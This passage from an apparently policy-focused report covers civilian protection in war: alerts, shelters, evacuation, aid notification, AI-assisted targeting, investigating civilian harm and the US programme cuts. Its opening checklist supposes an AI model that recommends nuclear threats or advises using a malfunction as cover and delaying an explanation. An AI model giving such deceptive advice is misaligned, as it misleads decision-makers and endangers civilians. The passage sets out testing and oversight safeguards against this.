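- **Repeat the question.** A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers has a 67 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five tries, and 89 per cent in ten. Staff should see the whole spread, with the options in a different order each time.
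- **Change what should not matter.** Remove the deadline, swap the two countries' names or ask in another language. If the advice changes and nobody can give a good reason, leave it out.
- **Put concessions on the list.** Include an apology, a pause and "none of these", because a model may not suggest them.
- **Test before the crisis.** Use realistic deadlines and a losing position, and do not tell the model that it is a test. Then keep that version and its instructions, since an update can change the results.
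- **Refuse to exploit an accident.** If the model suggests using a malfunction as cover or delaying the explanation, a named official rejects the advice and sends the notice.

Software can run the repeated questions in parallel within minutes, so reading and tracing take up most of the time. Staff who cannot spare that time can still use the model to translate the rival's next message.

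## Protecting civilians while the fighting continues

People near the fighting need protection that does not depend on what leaders decide next or on why the first weapon fired. In rough order, they need a warning, somewhere to shelter, a way out, working hospitals and utilities, and aid from outside. The times in the table are estimates.

| Measure | Who acts | What must exist beforehand | How soon it helps |
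|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The armed forces detect the threat and a civil defence agency alerts the public | Sensors, alert software and a duty officer with authority to use it | Seconds to minutes |
| Shelter | Residents, schools and building owners | Shelters within walking distance | Minutes |
| Evacuation | Local government and bus companies | Vehicles, routes, reception centres and a list of people who need help | Hours to days |
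| Power, water and hospitals | Utilities and hospital managers | Generators, fuel and spare parts | Seconds for a generator, weeks or months for major repairs |
| Safe movement of aid | Aid groups, the UN and both armed forces | Named contacts and a common format for coordinates | Hours to days |

### What the law asks of attacker and defender

Two articles of Additional Protocol I set out the legal responsibility for these measures, and Article 57 covers the attacker's share. An attacker must verify targets, choose weapons carefully, and take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements. It must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

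Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stresses in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that the duty to call off an attack when the facts turn out to be different binds the pilot as well as the planner. He gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In the first, planners began to doubt that a convoy was military after a series of attacks on it. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles and called off the attack. In the second, a pilot noticed a church near the radar he had just fired at and steered the weapon into woods in mid-flight. An autonomous weapon out of radio contact would have to detect such a change itself.

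Speed makes these duties harder to fulfil. Quéguiner cites reports from Iraq in 2003 that American checks on likely civilian harm worked fairly well for targets planned in advance, but much less well for targets that appeared suddenly. A decision-support system that proposes hundreds of targets a day could make most strikes as rushed as those on targets that appear suddenly.

Article 58 covers the defender, who must, as far as feasible:

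- move civilians away from military objectives;
- avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas;
- take other necessary precautions, such as building shelters and installing alarms.

Some states objected that this required too much. Switzerland pointed out that its people and its army would have to share the same valleys. The words "as far as feasible" partly address that objection, but Quéguiner notes that the article still requires governments to spend money and make practical arrangements in peacetime, which makes it close to a legal duty to prepare. A government that builds a drone base beside an apartment block may breach it years before any fighting starts. The attacker would still have to take every precaution in article 57 to protect the residents, because one side's violation does not release the other from its obligations.

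### Warning the public

Since 2022 Ukrainians have received air-raid alerts through a phone app, social media and sirens. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) examined how 17 million phones moved in the minutes before and after more than 3,000 alerts. Movement jumped within minutes of an alert. People could not know the exact minute of an alert in advance, so the jump was probably a response to it. In the first two months phones also lost altitude, which suggests that people were going underground.

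To estimate the effect on casualties, the researchers used a pattern from the early months of the war, when greater movement after an alert was followed by fewer casualties. They calculate that the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties from March to September 2022. The lower figure assumes that people would have taken some shelter without an alert. These totals equal 35 to 45 per cent of recorded casualties, which implies that about 3,600 were recorded. By this estimate, the alerts reduced casualties by roughly 26 to 31 per cent from what they would otherwise have been. The evidence that people moved after alerts is stronger than the casualty estimate, which assumes that greater movement caused the fall in casualties.

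The response weakened as the war went on. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **People had found shelter closer to home.** But phones stopped losing altitude too, so people were not going underground instead.
- **People were staying indoors behind two walls**, as the government advised when no shelter was near. But the response fell almost equally among phones that were away from home.
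- **People had learned to ignore false alarms.** But the response fell just as much where false alarms were rarer.
- **People were tired of alerts.** The response fell most where people had recently spent the longest time under alert, which fits this explanation.

If people had kept responding to alerts as they did at first, a further 8 to 15 per cent of the recorded casualties might not have happened. On days when the government also issued nationwide warnings about Russian plans, the response was about 50 per cent larger than usual. Officials might therefore do well to explain why a threat is serious, although people would probably tire of explanations too if every alert included one.

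#### Missed attacks and false alarms

Whoever sets up a warning system has to choose how much evidence should trigger an alarm. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but gives more false alarms. Suppose that a city faces 100 attacks a year, that each would kill ten people if nobody sheltered, and that sheltering cuts a person's risk of death by 80 per cent.

| Setting | Attacks detected | False alarms | Share of people who shelter | Deaths |
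|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 50 | 70% | 552 |
| Sensitive, people keep responding | 98 | 600 | 70% | 451 |
| Sensitive, people grow tired | 98 | 600 | 50% | 608 |

The sensitive setting saves about 100 lives if people keep responding, but leads to 56 more deaths if the share who shelter falls to half. The two settings result in the same number of deaths when about 57 per cent of people shelter. To choose well between them, a city therefore needs to measure how many people still respond, in addition to collecting radar data.

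The Ukrainian results suggest that time under alert matters more than the proportion of false alarms. If every alarm in the example lasts an hour, residents spend 130 hours a year under alert on the strict setting and 698 on the sensitive one. Officials can reduce those hours without missing any attacks by ending alerts promptly and sending them only to the districts at risk. *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018) describes a US rule requiring phone companies, by November 2019, to keep alerts from reaching more than a tenth of a mile beyond the affected area.

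#### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, Hawaii's emergency management agency told the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The recording that started the exercise contained the word "exercise" three times but also the text of a real alert, and the officer on duty believed the attack was real. The day supervisor was out of the room because of a misunderstanding at the change of shift.

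The agency that sent Hawaii's false missile alert did not require a second person to approve it. A Federal Communications Commission official told senators that a second signature would have prevented the alert, since only one employee had misunderstood (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). Phone companies and most broadcasters passed the message on within seconds, as the system's designers intended.

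The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* records that the agency posted a first notice on social media 13 minutes after the false missile alert and sent a correction through the alert system after 38 minutes. The agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. A missile from North Korea would have taken only about 20 minutes to arrive, so some people probably worked out that the alert was false before the agency told them.

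The FCC recommended that two people approve any alert that affects much of the population, that test software look clearly different from the live version, and that agencies send corrections over the same systems as the original alert. Getting a second approval takes a few seconds if the other officer is at the next desk, but the delay could be deadly if that officer is asleep at home. Correcting an alert involves no such trade-off, because an agency can write and test the message in advance. Agencies that connect AI-enabled sensors to public alerts will need both a second approver and prepared corrections, since a software fault could produce an alarm that convinces every officer on duty.

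### Reaching shelter

A warning is useful only if people can reach safety before the weapon arrives. A drone that flies at 150 kilometres an hour and appears on radar 50 kilometres away leaves a city 20 minutes' warning. A ballistic missile may leave less than five. With five minutes' warning, people who need one minute to leave their building have four minutes to walk. Someone who walks 80 metres a minute can reach a shelter 320 metres away, but someone with a walking frame who covers 30 metres a minute needs one within 120 metres. If planners space shelters for the average walker, many older and disabled people will not reach one in time.

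People who cannot reach a shelter can put two walls between themselves and the street. Van Dijcke and colleagues consider this less effective than a purpose-built shelter, and drones have hit residential buildings in Ukraine. It is still the best option for many people, and the only effort required is teaching it.

Shelters also determine which parts of ordinary life can continue. In Ukraine, except near the front, children attend school in person where there is a suitable shelter and online where there is not, according to The Strategist's *Ukrainian civil defence is integral to the response to Russia’s invasion*. For long alerts, a shelter needs water, toilets and a phone signal so people do not leave too early or stay for hours after the danger has passed.

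### Moving people out

Evacuation is slower than sheltering, but it suits places where attacks will continue for days. In July 2022 researchers asked 2,006 people from war-affected regions of Ukraine to rate how well various messages would persuade residents of their city to leave. *Saving Lives During War* (Pompeo, 2025) reports that messages with a concrete plan, including free buses, pick-up points and departure times, scored about 5 per cent higher. It made no significant difference whether a message emphasised the lives that leaving would save or the deaths that staying would cause. Most respondents (82 per cent) already saw a real risk of death or injury from missile strikes.

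Pompeo calculates that a 5 per cent increase in evacuation would take 17,500 more people out of the Ukrainian-held part of Donetsk region. The experiment does not show that a plan would produce such an increase, because it measured opinions of messages rather than whether people left. In the survey, people who had been offered transport early in the invasion were 12 to 18 percentage points more likely to have left. This is more direct evidence about transport, but it is only a correlation.

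The number of buses limits how fast a town can evacuate people who don't have cars. Suppose 8,000 people in a town of 20,000 have no car, and the town has 40 buses with 50 seats each. If a round trip takes three hours, the buses need four trips, and the last ones leave nine hours after the first. If an attacker gave two hours' notice, 6,000 people would still be waiting when the attack began. If the town had agreed in advance to borrow another 40 buses, the last group could leave three hours after the first.

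The law requires an "effective" warning, which depends partly on timing. A UN commission on the 2006 Lebanon war noted reports that Israel had sometimes dropped leaflets only two hours before a threatened attack. A warning can also come too early. Quéguiner describes one that reached the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999, before NATO attacked the state broadcaster in Belgrade. NATO struck 11 days later, when the threat no longer seemed credible.

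Limits also apply when a government orders its own people to leave. In Quéguiner's reading, it should remove them only if it cannot keep them safe any other way, and only until the danger passes. The provision refers to the Geneva Conventions' ban on forcible transfers in occupied territory because its drafters knew that a state could use "evacuation" as a cover for expulsion.

#### Whether people who stay become targets

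Critics of evacuation warnings fear that an attacker will treat everyone who remains as an enemy. Some official statements support this fear. In 1996 Israeli forces warned that anyone who stayed in part of southern Lebanon after a deadline would be a legitimate target. In 2006 Israel's justice minister reportedly said that anyone still in the south could be considered a Hezbollah supporter, because civilians had had time to leave.

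Quéguiner calls that position legally untenable. A warning exists to protect civilians, so it cannot remove the protection they already have. People who stay keep their civilian status unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and the attacker must still verify each target, weigh the expected harm and take every feasible precaution. The UN commission on Lebanon reached the same conclusion. In 1996, Israel's forces limited their fire to selected targets when they saw that many residents had stayed, which was closer to the law than their warning had been.

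The law clearly protects civilians who stay after a warning to evacuate, but an attacker can still use the warning as an excuse for harming them. Software could make this misuse harder to see. Suppose 90 per cent of a town's 20,000 people leave. If an officer then sets the population of the evacuated zone to zero, a program that estimates civilian harm will report none for any strike there, although 2,000 people remain, likely including many who are too poor, ill or old to leave. Armed forces could require estimates to assume that some residents remain until there is evidence that everyone has left, and could bar programs from treating a person's presence in the zone as a sign of hostility. The warning could also state that those who stay are still protected, which would make it harder to cite later as a justification.

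Ending warnings because attackers may abuse them would also harm the people who can leave. The risk of abuse is a reason to provide buses for people who cannot leave on their own, and to keep a list of who has stayed. Civil defence staff should hold that list, since an attacker might use it to find particular people.

### Keeping power, water and hospitals working

People who shelter at home for a week depend on services that an attack may have cut. A hospital's generator can start within seconds, but one that burns 150 litres an hour empties a 7,200-litre tank in two days. If staff can halve consumption by switching off wards and equipment they chose in advance, the same tank lasts four days.

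Hospitals need water as well as fuel, because they cannot sterilise instruments or provide dialysis without water. Water pumps also need electricity, so a government that gives hospitals priority for generators but forgets the pumping station may still have to move the patients. If a large transformer is destroyed, building a replacement often takes more than a year, so a utility needs spares in storage before the crisis.

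Computer failures can close a hospital that has not been bombed. Staff need offline copies of essential records and practice working on paper. Aid groups have similar weaknesses. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that intruders accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people on ICRC servers in 2022, and that a breach at the UN's World Food Programme in May 2026 exposed data on about 600,000 households in Gaza.

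#### The digital emblem

A red cross on a roof marks a building as legally protected, but a hospital's server has no equivalent sign. The ICRC is developing a digital one and, after nearly four years of consultations, has chosen a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, according to ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. The design uses a cryptographic signature, so a person or program about to attack a system can check whether it belongs to a protected medical or humanitarian service. A machine-readable sign should be particularly useful against automated cyber tools, which may spread to a hospital's network even if no one chose to target it.

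The emblem is still a prototype. The ICRC presented it on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and several national Red Cross societies have tried it. Swissinfo expects the next phase of testing to take several years. Technical standards are also at an early stage. In June 2026, the engineers working on an internet standard were still drafting a list of requirements (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Emblems*). A related report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is due in January 2028 (ITU, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*).

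States will also have to add the emblem to the law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. They have updated the law for new technology before, adding a flashing blue light in the 1970s to identify medical aircraft at night.

Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* acknowledges that the digital emblem creates no new protection and will not block an intrusion. A hostile state could use it to find hospitals. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel replies that some people may have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, but that marking them made them safer. That precedent is encouraging about armies that want to obey the law, but it is weak evidence about criminals who hold hospitals to ransom. Until the emblem is ready, a hospital gains more from offline backups.

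### Getting aid through

Aid groups try to avoid attack by voluntarily telling the warring parties where their buildings are and which routes their convoys will take. This is called humanitarian notification. The UN has coordinated such a system in Syria since 2014, according to Chatham House. The NRC, a Norwegian aid organisation, describes the first three steps below. The last two take place inside the armed forces.

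1. The aid group sends coordinates and a description to the UN, usually to its humanitarian coordination office, OCHA.
2. OCHA passes them to a contact whom each warring party has named.
3. Each party, ideally, confirms that it has received them.
4. Its staff enter the details in the systems that they use to plan attacks, such as a no-strike list.
5. The people who approve and carry out a strike see the details in time.

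Warring parties must spare aid workers even when they receive no notification, and notifying them is not a request for permission. OCHA's *Civil-Military Coordination & Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)* makes both points explicit for Ukraine, where aid groups can submit their details online.

Notification has a mixed record. In Yemen, the UN's humanitarian chief called the system "largely effective", but attacks still hit premises on the list, according to Global Observatory's *Improving "Notification" Critical to Safe Humanitarian Work* (2019). GISF, a network of aid groups that works on security, quotes one aid worker in Yemen who believed notification had probably saved lives and another who called it an obstacle to access. Warring parties delayed convoys by not confirming receipt or by demanding excessive detail. The system also had to handle tens of thousands of sites and movements,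 and a list of that size is hard to keep up to date. The outdated data behind the Minab school strike suggest that old entries are dangerous, so each entry needs a date on which someone must confirm or remove it.

#### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones struck three vehicles of World Central Kitchen, a food charity, in Gaza, killing seven people: Zomi Frankcom, an Australian; three colleagues from Poland, North America and Gaza; and three British security staff. AI played no known part in the strikes. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accepted the next day that his forces were responsible, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). The government commissioned the report from Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces.

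The charity had told the Israeli military about its plans, but the notification process failed inside the armed forces. Israel's own inquiry found that officers had not read messages explaining that the team would leave the aid warehouse in cars. Drone operators had seen an armed man on one of the aid trucks, and an officer wrongly assumed that gunmen were in the cars. The charity's logos were hard to see at night.

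Binskin concluded that Israeli forces had probably mistaken the armed guards for Hamas fighters, according to ABC News' *Australian inquiry blames Israeli military failings for fatal drone attack*. He found serious failures to follow procedure, mistaken identification and poor decisions. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, made these errors worse, AAP reports. He did not think the forces had knowingly attacked aid workers.

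A better form or a faster message to headquarters would not have saved the convoy, because the information stopped short of the people who needed it. Several changes could help it reach them:

- The display that shows a drone crew its target also shows any notified convoy nearby, so nobody has to remember a message.
- The notification lists every vehicle and any armed guards, and covers the journey home as well as the delivery.
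- Aid workers have a number that reaches someone who can stop a strike within a minute. The Israeli drones hit the three cars one after another, so even a late call might have saved some of the passengers.

*Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict*, from the American research organisation CNA, addresses the first of these problems. It describes a prototype notification system that would replace improvised lists with consistent data that armed forces can feed into their own systems. This would remove some delays and typing errors, but only if the armed forces want the information. Some medical workers in Syria came to believe that sharing coordinates had helped attackers find their hospitals. Aid groups therefore need to be free to withhold a location without losing legal protection, as the law already allows.

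### What AI could add

Several tools in this section are already in use, including Ukraine's phone alerts and the UN's notification portal, but neither needs AI. The most direct proposals for using AI concern the attacker.

| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Phone alerts and online notification | In use |
| Notification data that flow into military systems | Prototype |
| Digital emblem | Prototype, with years of testing ahead |
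| Software that spots civilians or protected symbols and pauses an attack | Described in research, but without a named system in service |
| Software that advises commanders on expected civilian harm | Potential use |

The Belfer Center describes attack-pausing software that combines data from many sensors with observations of people's usual movements. It would help armed forces meet their duty to suspend an attack. Suppose a guided bomb takes 30 seconds to fall, and the crew can divert it until ten seconds before impact. If the software needs five seconds to recognise a child who walks into view, the crew can divert the bomb in time if the child appears in the first 15 seconds. With a human observer who takes 12 seconds to notice the child and react, the child would have to appear in the first eight seconds.

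The objects the software can recognise depend on how its developers trained it. Devitt (2022) warns that a system will not give civilians priority if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected objects. A model trained on 50,000 pictures of tanks and 500 of ambulances may do well in a general accuracy test and still miss ambulances. Buyers should therefore ask for separate results on ambulances, aid trucks and people carrying tools that look like weapons.

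Armed forces that own software for detecting civilians may have a duty to use it. Quéguiner argues that the law does not oblige states to buy the most precise weapons, but does oblige them to use the ones they have when practicable. The same reasoning seems to apply to this software, although it could also give a reluctant government a reason not to buy any.

If a system pauses whenever it detects a red cross, an enemy could exploit it by painting one on an ammunition truck. That would be a serious violation of the law, but it would probably work at least once. It is safer for the software to hold the attack and have a person look again, as NATO's planners did with the convoy in 1999. The delay does little harm if the target is a bridge, and much more if it is a launcher about to fire on a city.

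A greater danger is that officers will take the absence of a warning as proof that nobody is there. If the software spots 90 per cent of the people its cameras can see, but 60 per cent of the people near a target are indoors and out of the cameras' view, it will detect only 36 per cent of everyone near the target. Officers would still need notification lists, realistic population estimates and someone to telephone nearby hospitals.

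## Investigating, acknowledging and compensating for civilian harm

Even well-prepared forces will kill some civilians by mistake. Afterwards they have to establish what they did, tell the families, offer a remedy and correct the cause before it kills anyone else. Armed forces call this work, together with the precautions they take before an attack, civilian harm mitigation and response. The US Department of Defense has written an unusually detailed procedure for it in the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) and Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). The procedure covers strikes with or without AI.

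### From the first report to a remedy

The instruction leads from a report of harm to a response in roughly seven steps.

1. **Receive the report.** Any unit that learns that civilians may have died or been injured tells its command's civilian harm assessment cell, a small team with expertise in intelligence, weapons and the local language. The cell also accepts reports from aid groups, journalists and residents. It needs a time, a place, and some indication that people were hurt and that American forces may have been responsible.
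2. **Preserve the records.** Commands archive data on their operations as far as they can, since a complaint may arrive long after the strike.
3. **Look for a matching operation.** Reviewers compare the report with strike records, allowing for errors in the reported time and place. If nothing matches, they can recommend closing the case.
4. **Assess.** The cell or another unit decides whether American forces probably caused the harm, how many people died and why.
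5. **Investigate.** A commander can order a fuller inquiry if the case is complex or may involve misconduct. If there are credible signs of a crime behind the harm, the assessment stops and criminal investigators take over.
6. **Acknowledge and respond.** Commanders can express condolences, pay money, provide medical care, repair buildings, clear unexploded weapons or support a memorial. They may do so before the assessment is complete.
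7. **Correct the cause.** The command records what it learned and what its commander ordered in response.

Under the instruction, nobody directly involved in an incident may assess it, but the commander whose forces carried out the strike, or someone that commander chooses, approves the result and decides whether to offer victims anything. The instruction gives victims no right they could enforce in court.

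The standard of proof is "more likely than not", and assessors do not need imagery to meet it. They must reopen a case if new information could change the result. The standard is fair for a single case but can distort a total. Suppose each of ten strikes has a 40 per cent chance of having killed ten civilians rather than none. The expected toll is 40, but a command that counts only the cases that meet the standard will report none. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected toll is 60 and the command will report 100. Publishing the doubtful cases separately would let readers see how much the total depends on the cut-off.

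The action plan called for 166 initial posts. Of these, 30 were at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which would train staff and collect lessons, and 16 were at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Only 12 of the 166 were for assessment cells. By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all the posts, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2024).

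### What changes when software helped choose the target

Instruction 3000.17 lists the minimum data that commands should keep on each case, such as the date, location, weapon, units and type of target. The list does not include software. As after any AI failure, investigators need the technical logs and the exact version of the model. For an AI-assisted strike they also need several other records that a routine update could erase:

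- any instructions that users had given the model;
- the target database and no-strike list as they stood at the time, with the date of each entry;
- the targets that the software ranked lower or left out;
- what the officer's screen showed, and for how long;
- the supplier's test results and earlier complaints from users.

A command could freeze all of this automatically when the first report arrives. Its contracts would have to require suppliers to do the same, because a supplier may hold the only complete copy of the model.

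Investigators can then replay the decision, changing one thing at a time. In the invented example below, an officer approved a strike on a clinic that software had labelled a barracks. Investigators showed each version of the case to 20 other officers, mixed in with ordinary cases so that the officers did not know which one had gone wrong.

| Version of the case | Officers who approved the strike |
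|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 19 of 20 |
| The clinic's database entry is correct | 1 of 20 |
| The screen shows that the entry is eight years old | 6 of 20 |
| The officer has ten minutes instead of 30 seconds | 8 of 20 |
| The software is the previous version | 18 of 20 |

The latest software update made little difference, so restoring the old version would not protect anyone. Correcting the outdated entry would have made the most difference, but a better display or more time would also have prevented most of the approvals. The command should make all three corrections. Any one of them might have saved the clinic, so it would make little sense to assign 60 per cent of the blame to the data and 40 per cent to the officer.

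The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three journalists, shows how such failures combine even without modern AI. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that analysts had used a flawed method to locate the agency, that no targeting database held the embassy's correct address, and that reviewers caught neither mistake. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake, which suggests that even a detailed explanation may fail to persuade a rival.

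A government can compensate families before investigators have divided the blame, because it answers for its armed forces whether the database, the software or the officer failed. It can try to recover the money from a supplier later. Disciplining operators makes it harder to learn from failures, because operators who expect punishment have good reason to say little. The action plan drew on the military's procedures for investigating accidents. Aviation investigators commonly keep safety inquiries separate from disciplinary ones so that witnesses will speak freely, and the same separation would suit investigations of AI failures.

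### The cuts to the American programme

Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders to choose whether to cut 65 per cent of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington or close the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The department went on to cut much more than 65 per cent of the staff.

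| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |

The figures for the centre come from *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), and the others come from Defense One. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) puts Central Command's earlier team at ten people rather than 16, but also reports that one remains.

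Current and former defence officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later promised generals and admirals an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's leaders called the programme redundant. Saving money is a less convincing reason, since the whole programme cost about $80 million a year, a tiny part of the defence budget.

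The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 but had fully implemented none by the plan's deadline at the end of September. The Army had stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm that was due to open on 1 October 2025. Earlier problems included slow hiring and a steering committee that did not settle which offices were responsible for each task until December 2024.

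Federal law requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the centre. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre, but the law was still in force a year later. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. The under secretary for policy replied that it did comply, because it had appointed a responsible official and the centre still had full-time staff. He also said that the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities and expected a review of it to finish by the end of 2026.

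Critics went further than the inspector general. Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General's Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026) treats the breach as established. Members of the House Armed Services Committee told the Army's leaders the same at a hearing on 15 May, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Eleven senators had written to Hegseth in April, and ten Democratic lawmakers called the cuts a failure of leadership in a July letter, ProPublica reported. Restoring the posts would still take an order from Hegseth or a law setting minimum staffing.

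A partial reversal is possible. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed running a programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, which works across all the services. Defense One reported in August that this might happen soon. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a group on civilian harm that it had co-founded.

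Nobody knows how many lives the programme saved or how many were lost because of the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General reports that in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department measure the plan's results, and the department declined. Commanders who had used the programme supported it, which is meaningful evidence but doesn't show how many lives it saved.

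The effect on investigations is easier to estimate. Suppose 2 per cent of the 13,000 strikes on Iran in the first month each led to a report of civilian harm, and one person needed ten working days to assess each report. Central Command's planned cell of four people would need about three years to assess the 260 reports, and one person would need about 12 years.

#### An AI assistant for the backlog

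Turse reports that the centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Software could help translate reports and find strikes near a reported place and time, because a person can check both results.

Letting the assistant close cases would be dangerous. If a strike record gives the wrong coordinates, the assistant may find no match, and the inquiry into a family's deaths would end because of the same error that led to them. Staff could guard against this by checking a random sample of unmatched reports by hand. If they checked 50 out of 500 and found that three did match a strike, they would expect about 30 wrongly rejected reports among the 500. The centre's remaining staff might struggle to check even 50, and Turse's sources say the department has kept them from investigating major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

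### Counting the dead of 2025

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress found that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, and Defense One reports that 243 were wounded. The deaths came from the air campaign in Yemen that spring. The Yemen Data Project, which tracks the war independently, counts at least 238 civilians killed in the same campaign, 56 per cent more than the Pentagon, and 467 injured, according to The Intercept.

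The gap may partly close, because 15 Yemen cases were still under review when the department delivered the report in August 2026. An official told The Intercept that the department had so far found three incidents that "likely" harmed civilians, one of which killed 68 people at a migrant detention centre. With so few incidents counted, a decision about one large strike can change the total by almost half.

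The two sides also disagree about who is a civilian. American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people in 2025. The Pentagon counts none of them as civilians, and the administration calls them "narcoterrorists". The Intercept counts all of them as civilians and says the administration has offered no evidence for its label. Adding these deaths to the Pentagon's figure would bring the total above 270. More investigators could establish who was in a building, but they could not settle whether the government may treat suspected smugglers as combatants.

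Backlogs also make official totals hard to interpret during a war. In May 2026 the head of Central Command told senators that he had one active civilian casualty investigation, after 13,629 munitions had been used in Iran. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, had recorded reports of civilian harm on every day from 28 February to 8 April. Both accounts can be accurate, since a report is not proof and a formal investigation is only one kind of inquiry, but the single open investigation is not evidence that only one strike harmed civilians.

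### What governments have paid

Compensation for Iran Air flight 655, the airliner the USS Vincennes shot down in July 1988, is the closest precedent for a payment between hostile states after an error involving an automated weapon system. President Reagan expressed regret and offered to pay the families, but Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim, as part of a $131.8 million deal that also resolved unrelated claims. It did not admit legal liability, and Iran dropped its case.

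The families had waited more than seven years. The Navy had also given the ship's captain a medal for his time in command, which many Iranians took as an insult. A government expressing regret should probably check whether announcements planned by its other departments would make that regret seem insincere.

Settlements can be much faster. Less than three months after the Belgrade embassy bombing, the United States agreed to pay China $4.5 million for the dead and injured. It later agreed to pay another $28 million for the building.

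Civilians in recent wars have usually received far less than either group of families.

| Case | What the government paid or offered |
|---|---|
| Deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, mid-2000s | Normally up to $2,500 per death, and up to $10,000 with a general's approval |
| American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | $6,000 per death and $3,000 per injury |
| Strike on two family homes in Mosul, Iraq, 2015 | The United States offered the survivor $15,000; the Netherlands later paid him about €1 million |
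| Dutch strike in Hawija, Iraq, 2015 | About €4.4 million for local projects, with no payments to individuals |

These American sums are condolence payments, which the action plan says have served to express sympathy, not to provide compensation or relief. A commander decides whether to offer one, a payment is not an admission of fault, and the rules cover only "friendly" civilians. The last condition could exclude many victims in a confrontation between states, because an officer may be reluctant to call an enemy's citizens friendly.

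Congress capped these payments at $3 million a year in the law that Instruction 3000.17 cites as their basis. The Pentagon made no such payments in 2020. Compensation for Iran Air 655 averaged about $249,000 per person, and at that rate the yearly limit would cover 12 deaths. A government preparing for the loss of a ferry or an airliner would need a larger fund, or a quick way to ask its legislature for one.

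#### The Dutch cases

The Netherlands took part in the air campaign against Islamic State, and both Dutch cases began with faulty information. In Mosul, Dutch aircraft bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, which intelligence had wrongly identified as Islamic State buildings. The strike killed Razzo's wife and daughter, his brother and his nephew. Razzo refused the American offer of $15,000. In 2020 the Dutch government paid him voluntarily, without admitting liability.

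In 2015, Dutch aircraft hit a bomb factory in Hawija that held far more explosives than planners had expected, and the blast killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government publicly accepted responsibility only in 2019, after journalists had identified its role. In 2025, the defence ministry found footage of the damage that it had believed was lost.

The Dutch payment to Razzo shows that a government can pay a substantial sum without conceding a legal case. Hawija, where the Dutch government funded local projects instead, is a less encouraging example. Such projects can help a whole town, including families who have no documents to prove a death, but they do little for a widow who has moved away. A fairer scheme might make a modest payment to each family within a month and fund local repairs separately.

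The size of these payments seems to depend more on who is asking than on what they lost. Iran could take the United States to court, and Razzo had documents, fluent English and the attention of the American press. Rival governments could reduce this inequality by agreeing on a payment scale in peacetime, when neither knows whose citizens will need it.

### A rule that would stop the software

Under current American rules, a strike that kills many civilians does not automatically stop the software that helped choose the target. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that Congress change this. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger three things:

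- a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions;
- an independent review of the data and the approval process;
- a public explanation of the system's role.

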